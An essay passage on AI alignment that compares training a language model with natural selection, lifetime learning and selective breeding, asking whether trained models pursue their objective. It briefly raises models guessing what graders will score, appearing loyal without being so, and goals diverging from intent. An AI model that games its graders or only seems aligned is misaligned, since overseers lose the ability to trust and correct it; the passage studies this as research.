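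Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution in important ways, but think some of the differences make matters worse. The human genome is small, and selection can add only a handful of bits to it per generation, so it had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and an easy way to achieve this was for them to really be good friends. Gradient descent adjusts every weight after every batch of text and can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need for this shortcut. *Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar argument about empathy. People can use their own brains to imagine what others feel because other people have the same kind of brain, but an AI doesn't start out with a humanlike brain to use this way.

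These are plausible explanations of why friendship and empathy evolved, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that biologists are still guessing. If our kindness depended on a small genome and similar brains, then human evolution is a poor guide to which goals gradient descent will produce, good or bad. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* insists that the differences between evolution and AI training aren't relevant to the moral he draws. That is a fair defence of the modest claim that a learner's goals can differ from its training objective, but it doesn't support a forecast of how far they will differ.

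### Learning from reward in one lifetime

AI training can instead be compared to one person's learning, in which reward circuits adjust the brain directly. Here the relationship between training and values looks more straightforward. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and probably still wouldn't if they became very powerful. If the comparison holds, an AI will value things that were present, and that it was thinking about, when it received reward. Two AI systems with the same reward function could still end up with different values if their experiences differed.

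If training an AI is like learning in one lifetime, we should expect that the AI won't simply value its reward signal. Pleasure acts as a reward in human learning, but most people wouldn't press a button that gave them overwhelming pleasure and killed someone in their family.

There is far more evidence about human learning than about human evolution, because people learn all the time and researchers can run experiments on how they do it. But the billions of examples of human learning are less independent than they seem, because people have very similar reward circuits. A snake with human intelligence that grew up in a human family would probably acquire values quite different from a human's. An AI's reward function may be even less like human reward circuits than a snake's reward circuits are.

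The lifetime comparison doesn't show that it is easy to give a learner the goals one intends, because whether human learning succeeds depends on what counts as its target. If the target is whatever people end up valuing, learning can't miss it. If the target is the reward signal, people do miss it, as the example of the button shows. If the target is the values parents meant to teach, children often acquire them and often don't. Evolution also had a long time to select drives that brains readily turn into values. Food, company and affection give a child frequent feedback, but an AI developer may want a model to be honest even where nobody can check.

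### The three processes compared

| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genomes in a population | Connections in one brain | The network's weights |
| How often feedback comes | Over a generation, through survival and offspring | Within seconds for many rewards, much later for others | With every batch of text, then with every batch of scored answers |
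| What the learner can know about the objective | Early humans had no concept of fitness | People feel pleasure and pain, and some know about reward circuits | The model has read about losses, rewards and graders, and can often guess what will score well |
| Whether learning continues | Selection continues, but an animal's own genome stays much the same for life | Yes, for life | The weights usually stay fixed in use, though the model can use what it reads during a task |
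| Who inspects and corrects the result | Nobody | Parents, teachers and friends, who can see behaviour but not thoughts | Developers, who can test the model, examine some of its internal activity and retrain it |
| What imitating human text adds | Nothing | Some knowledge and values, in a brain that already has innate drives | Most of the model's knowledge, and many human patterns of behaviour, before reward training begins |

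Training resembles lifetime learning in what it changes and how often feedback comes. Once training ends, a language model is somewhat closer to an animal with a fixed genome because its weights usually stay the same, though developers can use its output to train the next model. Neither evolution nor lifetime learning has a stage in which the learner imitates millions of people before it has any rewards of its own.

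Another suggestion is based on the row about inspection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the work of a breeder, who chooses which traits to encourage. Like breeders, developers have purposes and can look at what they have made. But breeders can select only for what they notice. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and a breeder who wanted loyal dogs could easily end up with dogs that were good at seeming loyal.

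### What one example can support

Some conclusions hold whichever comparison is better. People don't pursue only fitness or only their reward signal, so training a learner on a precise objective doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that objective. In both cases, the learner's goals also depend on things the objective doesn't specify, such as what the learner could represent and what it happened to encounter.

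Some predictions rely on comparing training to evolution, such as that an AI's goals will be almost unrecognizable to its developers, or that a sudden gain in ability will turn a small mismatch in goals into a disaster. The more hopeful predictions, that an AI's values will resemble what it was rewarded for and will mostly survive as it becomes more capable, rely on comparing training to learning in one lifetime. Developers can correct a model partway through training whatever training resembles, but they may not notice what needs correcting.

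Evolution is also only one example. Every other species evolved under selection too, but as far as anyone knows none of them can think about fitness, so they tell us little about minds that can. A single case is enough to prove that something is possible, but tells us little about how often it happens. Suppose we start with no idea how often processes like this produce minds that don't pursue their objective, and treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Our estimate is then 1/2, and observing one such mind raises it to 2/3. If we also think there is only a 30% chance that AI training is similar enough to evolution for the example to count, and otherwise keep the estimate of 1/2, the result is

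0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.55.

The starting point is arbitrary, and an argument about mechanisms could justify a much larger change. But then the conclusion would depend on the mechanisms, which researchers can investigate directly in AI systems. Pope once gave evolution about 4% of the weight in his thinking about how training shapes values and human learning about 60%, but he later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* likewise argues that even poor evidence from trained AI systems is much better than the analogy. The CoinRun agent was far simpler than a human, but researchers could change its training and run the experiment again.
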